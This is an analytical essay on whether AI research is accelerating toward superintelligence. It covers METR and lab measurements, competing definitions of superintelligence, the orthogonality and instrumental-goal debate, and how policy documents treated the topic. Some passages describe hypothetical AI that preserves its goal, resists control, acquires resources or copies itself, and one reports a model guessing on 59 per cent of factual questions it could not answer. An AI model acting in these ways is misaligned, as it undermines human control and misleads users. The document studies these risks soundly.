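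How serious this is depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI in general has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature, so nobody can establish that ability as such is growing exponentially. Linear growth is just as hard to establish. The model of research effort avoids part of the problem because it only compares how long successive improvements take, though someone still has to decide what counts as an equal improvement.

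Thorstad had invited his opponents to supply another measure that showed consistent exponential growth. He said that nobody had done so, but a year later somebody supplied one.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed measuring them by the length of the tasks they can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on many tasks, most of them in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. This measure is easy to understand and relates directly to work. Across successive models, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

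METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Steady doubling every 3.6 months is ordinary exponential growth, the middle row of the table. The fall from seven months to 3.6 is an acceleration, but one improvement in training methods could have caused it, and it need not mean that doubling times will keep shrinking.

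The fastest progress has also been in work that a computer can check. Companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, and this works best when the program can reliably check them. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found acceleration on three measures that lie mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might be less general than it looked. METR included some tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Designing a good test is a fairly ordinary part of AI research. A machine that can't do it could still speed up the research greatly, but people would still have to decide what to try next.

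### How much faster the research goes

A time horizon measures what models can do, but the explosion argument concerns how much they help build the next one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They measured progress on a scale that combines the results of many tests, and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

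The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is even harder to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this on trust, although METR was free to report its overall conclusions and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

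If the figure is about right, the researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gave three reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, and growth in computing power had not sped up in the same way. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Second, researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, though people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

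Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The same arithmetic also gives reason for caution, because a tenfold gain in labour only doubled the pace of progress. The machines may be able to double it again without more computing power, but labour would have to become at least four times as productive again.

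In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents had completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The share rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

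Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic gives an estimate of how much the 46 per cent could speed up research. If research consisted entirely of equally long tasks of this kind, and agents did their share instantly while people did the other 54 per cent one after another at the old speed, the work would go 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. This is a toy calculation, since agents can also help with tasks they can't finish and try things nobody had time for before. OpenAI had warned in September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

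### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. At the end of November, its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in a Financial Times interview. Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop themselves, for the recent jump in ability and the faster release of new models. But he also said that nothing had changed overnight, and that investments the company had chosen six or seven months earlier had produced results one by one.

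The two accounts could both be true if the remaining problems are getting harder, because AI might then help a great deal with each release while overall progress keeps its old pace. This is the middle row of the table, with AI supplying the extra effort that more staff used to supply. Where the accounts do conflict, Kavukcuoglu's remarks are weak evidence of a speed-up, because he gave no measurement of one. He also had good reason to sound confident, since he was speaking for a company that had recently lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over its spending on AI. The October report does not refute METR's finding at Anthropic, because one company may use AI better than another.

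### Whether the loop gets stronger

Tom Davidson, who builds models of AI progress, separated two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's work at Anthropic. One is that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the evidence for this strong. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating even without more computing power, and here he was much less sure. He divided the feedback loop into three stages:

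- Better models supply more research labour. This was much stronger than he had expected.
- More labour produces more total research effort. He found this stronger than expected too, because progress had roughly doubled without a matching rise in computing power. That rules out the strictest bottleneck view, on which extra labour is nearly useless unless computing power grows with it. It leaves open that experiments become the limit a little later, which he had always found more plausible.
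- More effort produces better models. He changed his mind only slightly, since part of the recent acceleration came from new training methods that made progress easier for everyone.

An explosion requires the three stages together to repeatedly return more than they take in. METR's figures cover roughly one year at one company, during which the pace about doubled. Either a loop that will keep strengthening or one that is about to run short of experiments could produce that result. Nobody has published the most useful evidence, which would be a series of doublings that each took less time than the one before, with computing power held roughly constant.

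Davidson concluded that either outcome was still possible. He added that even without continuing acceleration, fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster. In the example above, a threefold speedup would cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.2, and ordinary exponential growth would then produce a thousandfold increase within a year.

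## What would count as superintelligence, 2014 to 2026

Superintelligence needs a definition whether AI research runs away or only speeds up. Good and Vinge could leave the term vague because no machine of their day came close. By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that no human had been able to solve, yet some leading models still made up answers when they lacked a fact. Whether such systems were superintelligent depended on the exact wording of the definition.

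### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book, Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". He left open how it would work and whether it would be conscious, because he was mainly interested in what it could do. He didn't quantify "greatly" or "virtually all", or list the domains. Most later definitions were attempts to fill one of these gaps.

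Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example was a copy of a human brain running on a computer at ten thousand times normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models already take in several books in seconds. That alone does not make them speed superintelligences, because they would also have to match people at everything else.

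A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group across many general fields. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in ten billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such people would live there at once. They would still have to read each other's papers. Engineers can copy an AI system with everything it has learnt, and the copies can share new experience directly.

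A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Bostrom illustrated the idea with people who have congenital amusia, who cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but are normal in most other ways. All humans may lack some talents in the same way without noticing.

Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the other two. Some would be easier to recognise than others, because an observer can time a fast mind and count the members of a collective, but a quality superintelligence might have talents that nobody knows how to test.

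### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom defined superintelligence by its capabilities and addressed its goals separately in the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to make paperclips or count grains of sand. Bostrom argued that humans resent free-riders and worry about their reputations because they belong to a social species, and that an artificial mind need not share these concerns.

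The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a very intelligent machine must be kind, but it does not show that harmful goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for treating the possibility of such goals as evidence that they are likely. Bostrom came closer to an argument for danger with a further thesis, that the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. For example, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could take people's steel without any hostility toward them.

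Two philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the standard case for existential risk, which is a risk to the survival of humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

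They thought both premises were true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, like the human kind but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon then tried using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, and a mind with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. The claim about control becomes doubtful if both premises concern instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is better than any human at winning Go games, but it has no information about anything beyond the board and threatens nobody.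 They concluded that the argument fails either way, though they accepted that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage.

The best reply came in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021) argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but argued that it would need some standard for judging its own goal. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. Since it still has its old goal, it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will usually be to keep that goal. Häggström allowed for exceptions. If a more powerful machine promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy it for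 refusing, the first machine would switch because that would lead to more paperclips.

According to this reply, a machine could be both superintelligent and indifferent to human life, because it could understand a moral view without sharing it, just as an atheist can be an expert on theology. The AlphaGo example is also weaker than it looks. AlphaGo is harmless because its skill covers only one board game. A machine that could pursue its goal by doing research, earning money and persuading people would have much more intelligence of the same purely instrumental kind.

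Häggström admitted that he had not settled the question of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's goals are. If such truths exist and understanding them is enough to motivate any intelligent mind, the machine might change its goal. His argument also assumes a machine with one fixed final goal. When a biologist asked why the machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal, Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never had the pure goal of maximising paperclips. That is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about whether engineers will build machines with such rigid goals. Despite Müller and Cannon's objection, the case for existential risk still holds as an argument about what could happen, but estimating how likely it is would require evidence about the goals that real training methods produce.

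### Levels, profiles and scores

Bostrom's definition also gives no way to tell how close a machine has come. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a scale based on how well a system performs compared with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
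| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than every human |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold was superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only at the emerging level. Superintelligence is the general version of the top level, a system that would outperform every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks (those that involve managing one's own thinking), such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.

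The scale rates systems by their results, regardless of how they achieve them. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or how many of them a system must master, and they proposed no benchmark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of it. The top level of Morris's scale also does not require a system to "greatly" exceed humans, as Bostrom's definition does. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would qualify, although a good research institute might still outperform it.

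Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, people could in theory match any superintelligence by first building one and giving it the problem.

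Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), another DeepMind group, supplied some of the missing detail in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divided cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. They proposed giving AI systems and people the same tests and reporting what percentage of the people each system beats on each faculty. They found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so a reliable profile of all ten faculties was not yet possible.

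Their proposed comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, would also make superintelligence hard to detect. A sample of a thousand might not include any research mathematicians, so a machine could reason better than everyone in it and still reason worse than many specialists. Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability.

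*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models against that standard. Its tests come from research on human intelligence and are grouped into ten domains worth 10 points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points for visual processing and none for storing new long-term memories. It could work with a long document during a conversation but could not retain what it learned afterwards, which the paper compares to amnesia.

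*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises adding the scores, because strength in one domain can hide that a system completely lacks another ability. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores instead would give zero. Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged this danger and recommended reporting all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person's prompts or must act on its own.

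The main problem with using the scale for superintelligence is that it stops at human level. Its mathematics tests go up to calculus, and GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a machine that solved the hardest open problem in the field would score no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues defined superintelligence separately, in nearly the same words as Bostrom, but gave no test for it.

A measure without a ceiling does exist in theory. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent on every task that a computer could in principle set:

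intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected performance on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, and a task whose shortest description is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many tasks and no general method for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use it only to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, so AGI and superintelligence need no sharp boundaries.

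### Discovery without end

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a different requirement, that a superintelligence be able to invent without end. They argued that people and societies gain knowledge and technology by continual invention, and that a superintelligence would need the same ability because it would by definition do a wide range of tasks at a level no human could match.

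They defined this ability from the point of view of an observer, who watches a series of products, such as designs or proofs, and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. A system is open-ended if its products meet two conditions:

- Novelty: something harder to predict always comes later. For every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
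- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes a later product easier to predict. If t′ comes after t and before T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Television static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns its statistical pattern and is no longer surprised. A television that keeps switching to random channels continues to surprise the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. AlphaGo met both conditions during its training, when it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. But it did so only in Go, whereas Hughes and colleagues judged that the language models of 2024 were general but not open-ended.

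Open-endedness is plausibly necessary for superintelligence, but it isn't sufficient, as AlphaGo shows. It is also hard to confirm, because no finite period of observation can prove that a system will keep producing surprises forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore allowed for systems that are open-ended for a limited time. For example, one agent that learnt to play a vast range of simulated games began to run out of novelty after about a month of training.

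The result also depends on the observer. In one illustration, a system designs a series of aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs surprising and learns from them, while a mouse learns nothing, so the system is not open-ended for the mouse. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence whose work people could not follow at all would fail the test with human observers. The criterion therefore suits machines somewhat ahead of people better than machines far ahead of them.

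### Two objections to comparing machines with people

These criteria treat intelligence as success at tasks. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling that success "superhuman". She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Vallor thinks this use of the word reduces being human to efficient calculation and encourages people to value human agency less.

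This is a fair objection to careless use of the word. A crane lifts more than any person, and nobody thinks it is more than human. But it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Bostrom's definition does not require consciousness, and a machine without feelings could still outmanoeuvre people. Vallor's point matters more when somebody announces that a machine has met the definition. "Virtually all domains of interest" ought to include judging what is fair and knowing how to comfort a friend, and social cognition is one of the areas where Burnell and colleagues found that good tests were missing.

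The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has nearly the opposite worry, that human concepts are too limited to describe what a superintelligence could do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that it would probably have options people could not have dreamt of. Nobody can give a direct example, because any option a human can describe is not one of them, so he imagines humans who somehow serve ants as an analogy.

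In one story, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When disease strikes the colonies, the humans have no remedy because medical research was never one of their tasks. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In a later story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and its members disagree. Conitzer concludes that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it were willing to follow them.

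The argument also makes superintelligence harder to measure, because examiners can test only abilities they can conceive of. Morris and colleagues suggested that a superintelligence might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals, but people can already describe those abilities. A machine with abilities that humans can't conceive of might score the same on every human test as a machine without those abilities.

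How much this matters depends on whether people would be like ants. Unlike ants, people have science and written language, and they can often follow a proof they could not have found. Conitzer acknowledges that many researchers who hope to instruct a superintelligence may have a less extreme machine in mind. Human tests and instructions might still work reasonably well for such a machine.

### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

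In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

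These systems have reached the narrow version of DeepMind's superhuman level, at least in parts of mathematics, since they solved problems that every human who tried had failed to solve. The originality of the Navier–Stokes work is less clear. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the systems completed an approach that people had already begun, which would still be an extraordinary feat but weaker evidence of a new kind of mind.

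According to the same article, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is the closest anyone has publicly come to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, though only in one field. The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, about as long as 440 people work in a year, while the experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard would have at least 100,000 working years. If that many experts could have solved the problem in a decade, the agents beat them easily on this one task. But nobody can test directly whether a machine meets this standard, because nobody will put tens of thousands of mathematicians to work on one problem with the computers of 2010.

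The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also fits the idea of open-endedness quite well, because it surprised experts and they could learn from it. The 2024 judgement that general models were not open-ended is therefore out of date for mathematics, at least over a period of months. We don't yet know whether the discoveries will continue, or whether other fields will see as many.

The same episode counts against calling the machine a quality superintelligence. If it were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, they could not improve on its work. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The machine reached the result first, but people could follow its idea and simplify it.

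Outside mathematics the record is more uneven. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October was 4 per cent, so frequent guessing is a fault of particular models, not of AI in general. People bluff too, and without human results on the same questions, the 59 per cent does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than an average adult at admitting ignorance. It does rule out the general superhuman level for that model, because some people surely admit ignorance more often. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem may have behaved differently.

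No publicly known system meets Bostrom's definition. Mathematics is only one domain, and the models that METR tried could not design useful tests of AI. That failure also rules out a speed superintelligence, which would have to do everything a person can do. It is less clear whether any system has reached AGI. Many systems would probably beat the median adult at most easily tested tasks, but the gaps that Burnell and colleagues found make it hard to say this of all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues' test could help, since anyone can use it to grade a new model by hand, but their published scores stop at GPT-5. On this test, a model that often guesses would lose points for making up facts.

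A quality superintelligence would be harder to recognize. One sign might be a computer-checked proof that mathematicians still could not explain or simplify after years of trying. Even that would not be conclusive, since great length alone can make a proof hard to follow.

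## How policy documents set the concepts aside, 2009 to 2024

While philosophers and engineers argued about what would count as superintelligence, scientific societies, governments and international organisations were writing reports, guidelines and laws on AI. Most of these documents mention superintelligence and the singularity briefly or not at all, and few discuss human enhancement. Their writers had several reasons for this. Some were good at the time, but not all of those still hold.

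### The AAAI panel, 2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of their field and asked them to report on the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxieties. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), presented its interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.

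The chairs gave little argument for this verdict. They came closest in comparing the AI panel's meeting with one in 1975, also at Asilomar on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists discussed new ways of altering genes. The chairs thought the two situations were very different. The biologists faced a sudden breakthrough and had recently suspended some of their research, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own scientists found somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from outsiders, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film with the same title.

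The subgroup that studied these fears wanted scientists to explain to the public why they were comfortable, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Nordmann was asking something similar of ethicists. But some subgroup members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and find out how likely its different forms were.

About five years later, Selman reported in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main cause was that machines were finally starting to see and hear reasonably well.

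### Two American reports, 2016

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the panel as the origin of a Stanford University study that would assess AI every few years for at least a century. For the study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (AI100, 2016), 17 experts considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. They covered eight areas of life, including transport, health care and work, and left out military uses.

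The experts found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They thought a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Their evidence was that no machine of the day was general-purpose or had lasting goals of its own, and that each application took years of specialised work. This is good evidence about the next few years, but we can infer very little from it about what is possible.

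A month later the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government. The council's technology committee discussed superintelligence directly but briefly. It summarised the idea of an intelligence explosion and noted that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because it judged that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away and that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified.

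The White House had asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected extracts from some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, thought that superintelligence and the singularity were decades away and might never happen. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI depended on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient.

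A respondent from Boeing was much more worried and, unusually, connected AI with human enhancement. He feared that the richest and most powerful people would copy their own brains into computers and so multiply their influence. He thought this might be worse than a superintelligence, because the copies would be as biased and self-serving as the originals. MIRI chose extracts about safety and long-term outcomes, so the selection shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

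The 2009 panel, AI100 and the White House committee broadly agreed, but they were not independent. At least five members of the 2009 panel later served on AI100's study panel or on the committee that supervised it, and the White House report cited AI100 for the history of the field. These connections make their agreement weaker evidence for the conclusion they shared.

### Two exceptions, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar. Participants produced 23 principles for AI, the last five of which concern "longer-term issues". One is that systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Another is that people should develop superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity. The organisers kept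 a principle only if at least 90 per cent of participants agreed with it.

Ninety per cent is a high threshold for such a disputed subject, but it was easier to reach because the institute had invited many people who already took the subject seriously and because the principles were carefully worded. For example, one principle advises people to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus about them, which both sceptics and believers can accept.

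A month later the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It mainly addressed who should pay when a robot causes harm, but it also acknowledged that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Mady Delvaux, the member from Luxembourg who prepared it, had written in her 2016 draft that this could happen within a few decades and might threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation, and perhaps to survive. The Parliament removed the timeframe and the warning from the final text.

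The resolution also has a section on repairing and enhancing the human body with robotics. It is one of very few documents of the period to cover both human enhancement and machines that surpass human intelligence, but it adopts no transhumanist aims. Members noted that enhancement raises difficult questions and asked hospitals to set up robot ethics committees to deal with the hard cases.

### A European draft and its final version, 2018 and 2019

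In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. The High-Level Expert Group, or AI HLEG, published a draft that December with a list of "critical concerns". The last item, "potential longer-term concerns", covers three developments that the group thought still seemed to belong to the very distant future:

- artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that might have experiences of their own
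- artificial moral agents, which would reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them
- AGI that improves itself recursively without supervision.

The draft discusses each in a detailed footnote. A conscious machine could suffer, and people might owe it rights. A self-improving one could lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully built them in, because its goals might change from one generation to the next. The group conceded that such scenarios may be very unlikely, but the harm could be very high, so it recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty. It put a warning before the passage that the text had been "highly controversial" among the members, who had not agreed how far these developments were a concern.

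According to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), a public consultation brought in more than 500 comments by 1 February 2019. The final guidelines followed in April. They keep a short paragraph on longer-term concerns and the mention of "unknown unknowns", but replace the draft's three footnotes with one. The new footnote explains that some people see AGI, artificial consciousness or superintelligence as examples of such concerns, while many others consider them unrealistic. The final guidelines also call for regular assessments, where the draft recommended investing in research. They use the word "super-intelligence", which the draft did not, and omit nearly everything the draft said about the danger.

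The group cut the subject because its members had to agree on a text, and both sides could accept a footnote that reported their disagreement. No discovery between December and April had shown the danger to be small. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the seven requirements that the final guidelines set for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. An employer could check a hiring tool against each of them. According to the European Commission, the group turned the guidelines into a checklist for this purpose in July 2020.

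### What the surveys of guidelines found

By 2019 so many organisations had published principles for AI that researchers began to survey them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, compared 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Sustainability, dignity and solidarity were the rarest of the 11 principles they identified, and solidarity appeared in only six documents.

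None of the 11 values is about machines that surpass people. That doesn't prove that all the documents ignored the subject, because the method sorts every passage under a general value. For example, a warning about superintelligence could be counted under avoiding harm, and the totals would not show it.

The German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2020) looked more directly for omissions in 22 guidelines, including the Asilomar principles. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80 per cent of them. The topics he listed as missing or rarely mentioned included malevolent AGI, machine consciousness, the political abuse of AI, and its hidden harms, such as energy use and the poorly paid work of labelling data. He thought guideline writers could justify leaving out AGI because it was purely speculative, but should correct some of the other omissions.

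Guidelines often omitted not only matters that seemed remote but also those that were awkward for the organisations writing them or that no technical fix would solve. Hagendorff's list of gaps includes low-paid data labelling, which people were already doing in 2020.

### UNESCO and the EU AI Act

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It contains nothing on superintelligence or the singularity. The closest it comes is a remark that AI systems could in the long term challenge people's special sense of experience and agency. UNESCO declined to give a permanent definition of AI, because the definition would have to change with the technology. It also asked governments to consider the ethical questions that brain–computer interfaces raise for human dignity and autonomy, and opposed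 giving legal personality to AI systems.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't use the words "superintelligence" or "singularity" either. The Commission designed its original 2021 proposal around particular uses of AI. Software that filters job applications, for instance, counts as high-risk, so the companies that make and use it must meet special requirements. The proposal had no rules for models that could do many different things. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, which were still under way when governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023.

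The Act now presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks. The preamble lists possible risks, including unintended problems of control, models that copy themselves and models that train other models. The last of these resembles Good's idea of machines that design better machines. The Act thus regulates some elements of an intelligence explosion without using the term, and leaves open whether one will happen.

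Human enhancement comes up once, briefly, also in the preamble. Legislators mentioned brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of manipulating people and did not discuss whether anyone should want one.

### Science fiction and missing evidence

A scenario can appear in bad films and still be possible, so resemblance to science fiction was never a good reason to leave the subject out. The European Parliament's resolution opened with Frankenstein's monster and still raised sensible questions about insurance. The films do mislead people by suggesting that a machine has to hate humans to be dangerous, and the Chamber of Commerce was right to resist that idea. But neither Good's argument nor Bostrom's depends on a machine being conscious, so the Chamber's answer did not address them.

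Some of the researchers also had a stake in how the public saw AI. The computer scientists who wrote to the White House feared that exaggerated hopes would lead to disappointment, then a backlash, and then less research. AI100's experts similarly warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground. These worries were reasonable grounds for calming the public, but they don't show that the public was wrong.

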